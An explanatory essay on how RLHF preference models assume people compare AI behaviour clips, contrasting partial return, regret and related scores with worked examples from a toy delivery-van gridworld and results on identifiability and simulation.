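# How people should judge behaviour when giving feedback to AI, and whether they can be steered to do so

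## What does a learning system assume about the person who compares two behaviours?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores each step the system takes, and training searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. For many tasks, nobody can write a good reward function. In RLHF, a person instead compares two examples of behaviour and picks one, and a program infers a reward function that would explain many such choices. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues, 2017) set out the version that most later work follows, in which a human overseer compares short stretches of behaviour and the environment supplies no reward. Companies have since used the approach to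 tune large language models.

A click on the left-hand clip comes with no explanation, and people with quite different values might all have clicked left. To infer values from clicks, the designer of the learning algorithm therefore has to specify how likely a person with given values is to choose each clip, which is called the preference model. If this model is wrong, the learned reward function can be wrong too, even when every answer was careful and honest.

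### One comparison in a small delivery world

Most of the experiments on this problem share a toy task, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, designed. A yellow delivery van moves around a grid, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Each move earns or costs something:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The van reaches the destination (the episode ends) | +50 |
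| The van hits a sheep (the episode ends) | −50 |
| A move on white road | −1 |
| A move on brick | −2 |
| A coin on the cell | +1 |
| A roadblock on the cell | −1 |

The last four add up, so a white cell with a coin on it comes to zero. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, so a van could circle over coins for ever without any net gain or loss. A van that tries to drive into a house or off the edge stays where it is and still incurs the penalty for the road surface. On the 10-by-10 map the researchers used to collect answers, the best route from every cell ends at the destination.

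Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them these rules by letting them drive the van on practice maps, with the rewards expressed in dollars. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. In one pair, the left-hand van doubles back and hits a sheep, while the right-hand van runs into a roadblock. For each pair, the person could choose either clip, answer "same", or answer "can't tell". The researchers threw out the "can't tell" answers and recorded each remaining answer as a line of data containing the first clip, the second clip and a label. The label is (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for "same".

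A toy world is useful because the researchers know the right answer. They taught people the reward function and hid it from the learning algorithm, so they can compare what the algorithm recovers with what people were supposed to have in mind. This assumes that people adopt the reward function as their own values for half an hour. Someone who hates to see a sheep hit may treat hitting one as much worse than losing 50 dollars. Knox and colleagues dropped participants who scored poorly on a test of the rules, along with anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This excludes people who were confused, but would not exclude people who understood the rules and still gave the sheep too much weight. The researchers also designed the map so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best driving is hard to work out, as in many real tasks.

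### The vocabulary

The van's *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, which here is just its location. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reward* is the number assigned to a single step, and *return* is the sum of rewards from some point until the episode ends.

In some tasks, later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of its full value, so the 50 at the destination would count as about 36. The delivery task has no discounting (the factor is 1), so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

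*State value* is the return that a van can expect from a given cell onwards. It depends on the policy, which is how the van chooses its moves, and by convention this is the best possible policy unless another is named. A van three moves from the destination on plain white road loses 1 on each of the first two moves and gains 50 on the third, so its state value is 48. One cell further back, the value is 47. The word "expect" matters only in *stochastic* tasks, where chance affects the result of an action. The delivery task is *deterministic* in all but one of the experiments, meaning that the same move from the same cell always has the same result.

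The person sees *segments*, which are short sequences of states and actions shown without rewards. Christiano and colleagues generally compared segments that began in different states. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised in April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues define each pair as two segments with the same starting state and length.

In symbols, $s$ is a state, $a$ an action, $\pi(a \mid s)$ a policy, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ the reward for the step taken at time $t$. A segment of $n$ steps is $\sigma = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n)$. The value of a state under policy $\pi$ is

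$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

and $V^*(s)$ is the same quantity under an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats from any state. A close relative, $Q^*(s, a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. The person's own reward function is $r$, and the algorithm's estimate of it is $\hat r$.

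### From scores to choices

People do not always give the same answer to the same pair, so a preference model has to output a probability. Nearly all of this research gets one in the same way. Give each segment a score $f(\sigma)$, and let the chance of choosing a segment grow with its score:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}}$$

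The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Dividing the numerator and denominator of the middle expression by $e^{f(\sigma_1)}$ gives the expression on the right, the *logistic* function of the score difference. The rule is known as the Boltzmann distribution, as the Bradley–Terry model in statistics, and as the Luce–Shepard choice rule in economics and psychology.

Suppose, for now, that a segment's score is the sum of its rewards. In one clip, the van crosses three white cells, two of them with coins, for a total of −1. In the other, it crosses three white cells with no coins, for −3. The difference is 2, and $1/(1 + e^{-2})$ is about 0.88, so the model predicts that 88 people in 100 would choose the clip with the coins. Conversely, if 88 in 100 do choose that clip, the best fit scores it two points higher. Many either-or choices can therefore yield the sizes of rewards as well as their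 order.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sensibly treats the rule as an approximation to something messier. Under the rule, only the difference in scores matters, and people answer more reliably when the difference is larger. Using it doesn't require believing that human values really are a single number passed through a logistic curve. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are wary enough of the rule that they also test a noiseless version, in which the person always picks the behaviour with the higher score.

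Under this rule, doubling every reward in the example raises the difference to 4 and the predicted share from 88 to 98 in 100, without changing the best route across the map. The overall size of the rewards therefore also measures how consistent the person is. Researchers who want to compare how well models predict people's answers first rescale the rewards to fit those answers.

Most datasets pool answers from many people, so the system learns one reward function for all of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the resulting score depends on who was sampled and on how the loss function weighs their disagreements, so it is not a neutral "human preference". Knox and colleagues also pool their participants' answers, and call the assumption behind doing so convenient but flawed.

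### From choices to a reward function

Training needs a measure of how badly the current guess $\hat r$ fits the answers. The usual measure is *cross-entropy loss*, which for each answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is close to zero when the model's prediction was confident and correct, and large when it was confident and wrong.

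| Lead of the first clip | Probability of choosing it | Loss if the person chose it | Loss if they chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The coin example is the third row: a loss of about 0.13 if the person went for the coins, and 2.13 if they did not. A model that calls every pair fifty-fifty scores 0.69 on average, which makes 0.69 the figure to beat. Over a whole dataset, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ as the two parts of the label, the loss is

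$$-\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\right]$$

An answer of "same" splits its weight evenly between the two terms, so the loss for that pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. The algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss. This is maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model in which the alternatives are segments. Once the loss stops falling, ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a high return under $\hat r$.

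*RENEW* (2026) still uses the same three labels, logistic rule and loss as earlier work, but applies them to a model of how the world behaves rather than a model of what people want.

### The missing piece

So far, we have only supposed that $f$ sums the rewards. As Knox and colleagues point out, the loss has no definite value until someone commits to a specific $f$.

A model's predictions can change a lot depending on how it assumes people judge. Suppose the van is in the middle of a long white road. In one clip it drives two cells towards the destination, and in the other it drives two cells away. (Knox and colleagues open their paper with a similar pair.) Both clips have a total reward of −2. If the model assumes people judge only by total reward, it predicts a fifty-fifty split, and the loss is 0.69 whichever clip the person chooses. If it assumes they also care where the van ends up,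 the first clip scores four points higher, because the van finishes four cells closer. The model then predicts that 98 people in 100 will choose that clip, and the loss is 0.02 if the person does and 4.02 if they don't.

Most people would presumably choose the clip in which the van is making progress. An algorithm built on the sum of rewards can fit that choice only by assigning more reward to the road in the chosen clip than to the road in the other, even though every cell actually has the same reward. If it has to score all white road alike, it cannot fit the choice at all. An algorithm built on the other score already predicts the choice, so it barely changes the rewards. The two algorithms therefore learn different rewards from the same choice.

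The main candidates for $f$ are the sum of rewards within the segment, how far the segment's actions fall short of the best ones, and how much the segment changes the van's expected total reward. All three assume that the person has a stable reward function in their head, but they differ on how the person uses it.

### Is, ought and help

Someone choosing between these candidates could be asking several questions. *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, 1988) sets out the standard distinction in decision research between how people do decide (descriptive), how ideally rational people would decide (normative) and what would help real people decide better (prescriptive).

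The chapter's best illustration is an experiment in which patients, students and physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Of every 100 patients, treatment A killed 10 immediately and left 38 alive after five years, while treatment B killed none immediately and left 26 alive after five years. When the figures were given as deaths, 61% chose B, compared with 37% when the same figures were given as survivors. This finding is descriptive, and normative theory mostly doesn't allow for it, since the information is the same either way. The prescriptive problem is what to show a patient who has to choose, and one option the chapter discusses is to give both sets of figures together.

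Bell and colleagues add that descriptive models should be judged by how well they fit observed choices, normative models by whether they are acceptable ideals of rational choice, and prescriptive models by whether they help. An argument against one kind of model need not apply to the others. In RLHF, a preference model can therefore predict people's choices rather badly and still be the one we would like them to follow.

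"Normative" means something different here than in decision research, where the best choice is the one that serves the chooser. *Judgment and decision making* (Fischhoff, 2010) describes normative analysis as finding the best course of action given the decision maker's own values. But a person comparing two clips of a van has no stake in the answer. Knox and colleagues instead judge answers by how much a learner could infer from them about the reward function behind them, so "ought" here refers roughly to how people should answer if they want the machine to understand them.

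Bell and colleagues also doubt that people have an orderly preference function waiting for an analyst to uncover. They think analysts can at best help people construct one. RLHF needs at least a useful approximation to such a function. In the delivery world, the researchers supply it by teaching people the price list, which is convenient for the experiments but doesn't resolve the doubt in other settings.

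Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the word *nudge*, define it as "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in a predictable way" while leaving every option open and economic incentives largely unchanged. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) describe choice architecture as the environment in which people choose, including features they never notice. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, objects that this definition of a nudge also covers plain facts and good arguments, which makes it hard to say what is new about nudging. He would reserve the word for influences that work through habits, biases and the limits of human thinking.

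The objection matters here because the ways of influencing people who give feedback differ in kind. Teaching someone to calculate a score is a nudge only in the loose sense. Rewording the question looks like a nudge in either sense, but the new wording may ask for something else, and a perfectly rational person would then answer differently. It seems clearest to call changes in wording or layout "nudges" and teaching "training".

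Researchers therefore need to know both which preference model people should follow when they compare behaviours and whether anyone can get them to follow it. Knox and colleagues studied which model to choose and explicitly set aside whether people can be influenced. In their conclusion, they leave that question to future work and suggest that changes to the interface might "nudge humans to conform more" to a good preference model. In an appendix, they write that they are confident such influence is possible, but they did not test it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same people, ran the tests. They call their approach prescriptive and say they aim to change only how a person turns their reward function into an answer, while leaving the reward function itself unchanged.

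## What are the rival models, and when do they disagree?

Researchers have proposed four main scores for $f$ in the logistic rule: partial return, regret, change in expected return and bootstrapped return. All four use the person's reward function. Partial return uses only that, while the other three also depend on what could happen after the segment ends. In the formulas below, $r_t$ is the reward on step $t$, and there is no discounting.

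### Partial return

The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards inside it:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

It is "partial" because a segment is usually only a piece of a longer episode. Christiano and colleagues popularised this score.

Under the partial return model, a person watches the clip, notes what the agent hit or collected, and adds it up. They don't need to know what lies outside the clip or how the task works, so two people with the same values but different beliefs about the map should give the same answers. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, think this runs against common sense, and they seem right. Someone who only wants to win at chess, for example, will judge a few moves by how they expect the game to go afterwards.

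Chess is an awkward case for partial return because the only reward comes at the end of the game. Any two clips from the middle of a game have the same partial return, even if a player throws away a queen in one of them. Knox and colleagues give another example, with two cars near a brick wall. The first is speeding towards the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. The second escapes a seemingly imminent crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second car's return and the first car's crash hasn't happened yet.

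Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still find partial return appealing because it makes learning a reward function simpler and because so much research already relies on it. An algorithm that assumes people judge by regret must re-estimate the best possible play every time it updates its reward function.

### Regret

Regret, which Knox and colleagues proposed as the alternative, measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones:

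$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad f(\sigma) = -\text{regret}(\sigma)$$

Each term is the best return the agent could expect from its current state minus the best it could expect after the action it took. The difference is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The score has a minus sign because lower regret is better. Marklund and Van Roy express the same model as a sum of each action's *optimal advantage*, which is the negative of that step's regret, and call the total the cumulative advantage.

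Perfect segments all have zero regret, the lowest possible, so they tie. A van that makes two perfect moves on the far side of the map scores the same as one that makes two next to the destination. Regret measures only the quality of the agent's decisions, not how good its situation was to begin with.

Calculating regret exactly is hard because a person needs to know the best available move at every step and how much worse the chosen move was. In the delivery world, this means finding the best route from several different cells. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a shortcut for this and then had them judge clips from a new game. Those people rated their ability to work out the score at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.0 among people who had learned partial return. Each group had only ten people, but the result is what one would expect from the formulas. The researchers also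 suggest that people could approximate regret by intuition. A viewer can often see that a van is driving sensibly without knowing what the best route is worth.

### Change in expected return

This score compares the agent's prospects before and after the segment:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

The last term is the return the agent could have expected at the start. The other two are the return it has collected since then and the return it can still expect. In the car example, the car heading for the wall scores very badly because the coming crash lowers the value of its final state.

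Knox and colleagues used the formula as a version of regret for tasks without chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a separate model because it gives different answers from regret in tasks that involve chance.

It requires less than regret does, since the person has to value two states but doesn't have to judge each move. If both segments begin in the same state, the starting value cancels out, and the person only has to add what the agent has collected to the most it could still get. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught this shortcut as the "biggest possible final score".

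### Bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy's own proposal looks similar, but there is no star on the $V$:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

Here, $V(s_n)$ is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, and it may be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which adopts the model, describes this term as anticipated rewards. The score is "bootstrapped" because it uses this estimate in place of the actual future reward.

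An example shows why a model should allow for people's estimates being wrong. Two people want a robot to reach some treasure as quickly as possible. One knows that moving left leads to a dead end. The other thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, close to the treasure. They therefore choose different clips, even though they want the same thing. If the learning algorithm assumes that people judge by regret and know the true map, it can explain the mistaken person's choice only by inferring that they like having the robot at the left-hand edge. If it instead assumes that people judge by bootstrapped return, it uses their answers to estimate $r$ and $V$ separately, so it can attribute the choice to a mistake about the map.

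Similarly, in chess, a person may keep choosing clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The algorithm should learn that the person wants to win, without also learning that they value capturing queens for its own sake.

Of the three scores that include future reward, bootstrapped return is the most tolerant of human error, because the person's estimate doesn't have to be good. But the algorithm has more to do, because it has to learn two functions from the same set of answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return out of their experiments.

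### Two cells of progress or two coins

The models disagree in a simple case from the delivery world. A van is five moves from the destination on plain white road. In segment A, it drives two cells towards the destination. In segment B, it drives two cells away, and each of those cells has a coin on it.

The move into the destination earns 50 with no road penalty, so the best return from the starting cell is 46 (four moves at −1, then 50). Segment A has a partial return of −2 and leaves the van three moves away, where the state value is 48. In segment B, the coins cancel out the road penalty, so the partial return is zero, and the van ends seven moves away. The state value there is 45, rather than the 44 it would be on plain road, because coins are permanent and one offsets the penalty for a move on the way back.

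| | Segment A (towards the goal) | Segment B (over the coins) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | 0 |
| Value of the start | 46 | 46 |
| Value of the end | 48 | 45 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −1 |
| Regret | 0 | 1 |

Under partial return, B leads by 2, so the logistic rule predicts that 12 people in 100 would choose A. Under regret, A leads by 1, so the rule predicts 73 in 100. A's lead is small because the detour does little damage. A van that drives perfectly after segment B still finishes with 45, compared with 46 after segment A.

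Bootstrapped return depends on the beliefs of the person judging. Someone with accurate estimates would score A at 46 and B at 45, which again means that 73 in 100 people would choose A. Someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around and that the destination is two moves beyond the coins would put the end value of B at 49. B would then lead by 3, and only about 5 in 100 people with that belief would choose A.

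### Why the values in the middle cancel

In the table, regret is the negative of change in expected return. This is no accident. When an action always has the same result, the expected return from taking it is simply the reward it earns plus the value of the state it leads to, so $Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The regret of one step is therefore

$$V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

For the two steps of segment A, this gives (46 + 1 − 47) + (47 + 1 − 48). The 47 in the middle appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it disappears. In a longer segment, every value between the first and the last disappears in the same way, which leaves

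$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t - V^*(s_n)$$

This is the change in expected return with the sign reversed. The two models therefore make identical predictions in deterministic tasks, so an experiment in such a task cannot show which one people follow.

Segment B's two steps have regrets of (46 − 0 − 45) = 1 and (45 − 0 − 45) = 0, so the whole loss comes from the first move. Once the van is on a coin, it could move back and forth between the two coins indefinitely without adding to its regret, because it could still get a return of 45 afterwards. With a discount factor below 1, the delay would add to its regret.

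### A winning lottery ticket

The models disagree when chance is involved. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 10 with probability 0.05. The expected winnings are 0.5, so buying a ticket has an expected return of −0.5. Not buying has a return of zero, so it is the better choice and the starting state has a value of zero. Each clip below ends with nothing further to gain or lose.

| | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
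|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ticket that loses | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A ticket that wins | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

Suppose people compare a clip of a winning ticket purchase with a clip of someone who doesn't buy. The purchase scores 9 higher under both partial return and change in expected return, so the logistic rule predicts that more than 999 people in 1,000 would choose it. Regret is 0.5 for the purchase and zero for not buying, so under regret the rule predicts that 62 in 100 would choose not buying, which is the better decision.

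The gap between regret and change in expected return is a measure of luck. For any single step,

$$\underbrace{r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}_{\text{change in expected return}} = \underbrace{Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)}_{\text{minus the regret}} + \underbrace{r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{luck}}$$

The winning ticket's 9 is −0.5 for the decision plus 9.5 for luck, and the losing ticket's −1 is −0.5 for the decision plus −0.5 for luck. Luck averages zero over many tickets (one gain of 9.5 for every nineteen losses of 0.5), but the person comparing two clips sees only one draw.

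Partial return and change in expected return agree about the ticket because the winnings arrive before the clip ends. If the clip stopped after the winning number came up but before anyone paid out, the partial return would be −1. Change in expected return would still be 9, since the value of the final state would include the winnings still to be paid, and regret would still be 0.5. Partial return would then favour not buying, as regret does, but it would do so even if the ticket were about to pay a million, because it leaves out rewards that arrive after the clip ends.

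Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the same disagreement with a delivery map that has tunnels. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. Suppose a van enters when it shouldn't but, by luck, comes out near the destination. It has collected little reward so far, but its expected future return is now high, so it scores well on change in expected return. It scores badly on regret because entering the tunnel was a mistake.

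It isn't obvious which of these answers a person *should* give to a question like "which do you prefer?". Winning 10 is better than not winning it, but buying the ticket was still a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that answers based on partial return show that winning beats losing, while answers based on regret show that buying is a bad idea. Under regret, a winning purchase and a losing purchase are tied, so comparing them directly would yield no preference.

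### When the choice of model makes no difference

Regret and partial return can also agree. In a deterministic task, write $\Delta V$ for the value of a segment's end state minus the value of its start state. The lead that segment 1 has under regret is then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = \Big[\textstyle\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big] + \Big[\Delta V(\sigma_1) - \Delta V(\sigma_2)\Big]$$

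The first bracket is the lead under partial return, so the two models make the same prediction whenever the second bracket is zero. Knox and colleagues single out one case that guarantees this, when the segments start in the same state and both end the task. The starting values are then equal, and both end values are zero because no reward is left to earn.

Suppose both clips in the van example continue until the van reaches the destination by the best route. The van in segment A finishes with a partial return of 46 and the van in segment B with 45. Their regrets are still 0 and 1. Both models now give A a lead of 1 and predict that 73 people in 100 would choose it. The A clip is four moves shorter, but the researchers treat a finished episode as one that continues with zero reward, which makes the lengths equal. The models disagreed earlier only because of where the clips stopped. Partial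 return leaves out everything after the first two moves, which a person who sees only those moves has to work out.

All of this depends on the task being deterministic. The lottery ticket clips start in the same state and nothing follows either one, but partial return and regret still disagree about them.

Bootstrapped return makes the same predictions as change in expected return if the person's estimates are the true optimal values and both segments start in the same state. It has no term for the value of the starting state, so different starting points can matter a great deal. For example, suppose two vans each make two perfect moves on plain road, one starting five moves from the destination and the other fifteen. They tie under regret and change in expected return. Under bootstrapped return, the first van scores 46 and the second 36, so the first is almost certain to win the comparison.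 Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a term for the starting state would let their model cover change in expected return too.

At the other extreme, bootstrapped return becomes partial return if the person expects no further reward after either segment, which amounts to setting $V$ to zero everywhere. The two models also agree if both segments end in the same state, because the person then expects the same future reward after each.

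### What the models take for granted

Each of the four scores normally goes into the same logistic rule, which depends only on the difference between the two behaviours' scores. A difference of 1 therefore gives a 73 in 100 chance of preferring the higher-scoring behaviour, whether anybody could spot the difference or it would take ten minutes of planning to find. This seems most damaging for regret and change in expected return, because the difficulty of calculating them varies so much from pair to pair. Calculating partial return is mostly a matter of counting.

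The regret model adds the assumption that people can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues compare this to the common assumption in imitation learning that the human demonstrations an algorithm copies are optimal or close to it. They accept that their assumption will be less true when people know less about the task. They deliberately violated it in their own delivery map by making the best routes hard to find.

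Regret also assumes that people will prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome. Change in expected return doesn't assume this, but it still requires people to know how the task works and what the best play from each state would be worth. Bootstrapped return doesn't require even that knowledge, which is its main advantage in tasks that people understand poorly.

The star in $V^*$ and $Q^*$ means that the model also assumes the person imagines perfect play after each move, even if the agent on the screen has never played nearly that well.

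## Which model would we want people to follow?

If we could choose how people turn their values into answers, Knox and colleagues would choose the preference model whose answers give a learner the most information about which policies are optimal. By this standard, even a sincere evaluator is useless if they answer "same" to every pair, because those answers would fit any values.

### When the answers are enough

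Knox and colleagues make the standard precise by asking whether a model is *identifiable*. Imagine a simulated person who has a true reward function $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$, and who answers exactly as a preference model $P$ prescribes. This person compares every possible pair of $n$-step segments, infinitely many times each. A learner that also assumes $P$ then searches all possible reward functions and discount factors for a combination $(\hat r, \hat\gamma)$ with the lowest cross-entropy loss. Several combinations may tie for lowest. The model is identifiable if, in every task and for every segment length, all of them satisfy

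$$\Pi^*_{(\hat r, \hat\gamma)} = \Pi^*_{(r, \gamma)}$$

where $\Pi^*$ is the set of optimal policies.

The learner doesn't have to recover the exact rewards. Doubling every reward by mistake, for example, would do no harm. But the condition has to hold in every task, so a model fails if there is even one task in which two reward functions lead to the same answers but make different behaviour optimal.

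### Why regret passes

Knox and colleagues prove that regret is identifiable under any model in which people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when their regret is equal. The logistic rule meets these conditions, as does a model in which people always choose the segment with less regret.

1. With unlimited answers, the loss is lowest when the learner's predicted probability for each pair matches the actual share of answers. The true reward function achieves this, so any reward function that ties with it must make the same predictions.
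2. These probabilities rank the segments. If one segment wins more than half of its comparisons with another, it has less regret. The learned and true reward functions therefore rank all segments in the same order.
3. Regret is never below zero, and it equals zero only when every action in a segment is optimal. Some optimal action exists in every state, so the top of the ranking always consists of exactly the optimal segments. The two reward functions therefore agree on which segments are optimal.
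4. An action is optimal in a state if it appears there in an optimal segment. The two reward functions therefore agree on the optimal actions in every state, and this determines the optimal policies.

The third step wouldn't work for partial return. The highest-ranked segments would be those that collect the most reward, such as those in which the van reaches its destination. We can learn little from these segments about what a van on the far side of the map should do.

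With one-move segments, answers based on regret work much like an answer key. A best move anywhere ties with every other best move and beats every mistake, so the learner only has to collect the moves that nothing beats. The theorem isn't very surprising, then, because the person must already know the best move from every cell.

### A gamble at even odds

Partial return fails the same test. In the simplest counterexample from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one with an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if the win is worth 9, the average falls to −0.5 and the agent should take the safe action.

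Now suppose a noiseless person compares clips of the three possible results.

| | Win worth 9 | Win worth 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Play safe | Gamble |
| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Ranking by regret | Safe, then win and loss tied | Win and loss tied, then safe |

Under partial return, the answers are the same in both columns. They show that winning beats doing nothing and that doing nothing beats losing, but not whether the win is big enough to justify the risk. More answers don't help the learner, because they all repeat the same ranking.

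In economists' terms, these answers yield only an *ordinal* utility function, which ranks outcomes. Deciding whether to gamble requires a *cardinal* one, which also measures the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, people reveal cardinal utility through choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Regret scores an action by the average of its possible outcomes, so comparing actions by regret means comparing lotteries.

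Change in expected return doesn't have this advantage. It counts luck, so it ranks the three clips the same way partial return does. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Partial return can also fail when outcomes aren't random. Suppose an agent can leave a building through a door, for a reward of −10, or take a detour of two moves with equal rewards. If each detour move gives −4, the detour is better (−8 against −10). If each gives −6, the door is better (−10 against −12). But a person who compares single moves by partial return, and makes no mistakes, will prefer a detour move to the door in both cases. Knox and colleagues build similar examples for longer segments by making the detour longer than the segment.

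### Adding a constant to every reward

If we add 2 to the reward for every move in the delivery world, a move on plain white road earns 1 instead of −1, so the best plan is to drive around forever and never reach the destination. But comparisons by partial return don't change, because every three-move clip gains 6 and the difference between any two stays the same. Adding noise to the comparisons doesn't help, because the probability of preferring each clip also stays the same.

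This can happen in any task whose episodes can differ in length, which includes most tasks that end on success or failure. If every episode from a given state has the same number of steps, adding a constant is harmless because it adds the same total to every plan. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be partly why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length.

Regret avoids the problem because it depends on what the best plan is. If the best plan is never to arrive, driving towards the destination is a mistake, and the person's answers change accordingly.

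Including clips that end early can repair some of partial return's failure. Suppose one van reaches the destination on its first move and then sits there for two steps with no reward, while another reaches it on its third move. Under the true rewards, the clips are worth 50 and 48, so the logistic rule predicts that 88 people in 100 will prefer the first. With 2 added to every actual move, they are worth 52 and 54, and the prediction falls to 12 in 100, so the learner can tell the two reward functions apart. Knox and colleagues added pairs like this to their data because partial return had done so badly without them.

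### Single steps and the discount factor

If segments are one step long, partial return is just the reward on that step. The discount factor only affects later rewards, so it has no effect on the answers.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 6 now, or take nothing now and 10 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 9 and is the better choice. With a factor of 0.5, waiting is worth 5 and the agent should take the 6. Someone who compares single steps by partial return will prefer 10 to 6 and 6 to 0 with either discount factor.

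Someone who uses regret will answer differently in the two cases. With a factor of 0.9, taking the 6 has a regret of 3 and waiting has none. With a factor of 0.5, waiting has a regret of 1 and taking the 6 has none.

A designer could avoid this failure by telling the learner the discount factor, as earlier work on identifiability assumed, but the designer would first need to know it. Knox and colleagues note that people don't generally discount the future by a constant factor per step, so a person may not have a single discount factor.

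### How much does noise help?

Random error, normally a nuisance, can help partial return with the gamble because, under the logistic rule, we can infer the size of the gap between two outcomes from how often people make mistakes.

The learner needs to know whether the win is larger than the loss. If the loss is 10, the person will wrongly prefer it to the safe outcome about once in 22,000 answers. They will wrongly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. With unlimited answers, the learner can compare how often the person makes each mistake and work out whether to gamble.

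This is not a practical way to learn anything, because hitting the wrong button once in a hundred answers would swamp the signal. The method works better for a less consistent person, whose answers follow the same rule with every reward divided by ten. They would choose the safe outcome over the loss 73% of the time. They would choose the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win is worth 11, or 71% if it is worth 9. Even so, the learner would need thousands of answers to tell 73% reliably from 75% or 71%, and the result would depend on the person's errors following the logistic curve closely.

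Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise an "undesirable crutch", which seems fair. Designers usually include noise to allow for human error, and it would be strange to depend on people making exactly the right kind of errors. Still, because of noise, the gamble is weaker evidence against partial return than the table suggests. The problems with added constants and single steps are more serious because noise doesn't fix either of them.

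### A hundred random worlds

Proofs about infinite data might not matter much when there are only a few hundred answers, so Knox and colleagues also ran a simulation on 100 randomly generated versions of the delivery world. The maps ranged from 5 by 3 to 10 by 15 cells and varied in their rewards and in how many hazards and bonuses they had. Each clip started in a random cell and showed three random moves.

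For each world, the researchers generated one set of answers by partial return and another by regret, using the same pairs of clips, and then had each model learn from its own answers. This shows how well each model could do if people followed it perfectly, which is the right test for a normative claim. They ran the test both with noiseless answers and with answers drawn from the logistic rule.

The researchers then computed the best policy for each learned reward function and measured its average return under the true one. They scaled the scores so that random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. Regret produced near-optimal driving in more worlds than partial return did at every dataset size, with and without noise. They also compared the two models' scores across the worlds at each setting, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is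 a paired test. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 86% of these comparisons and at the 0.01 level in 57%.

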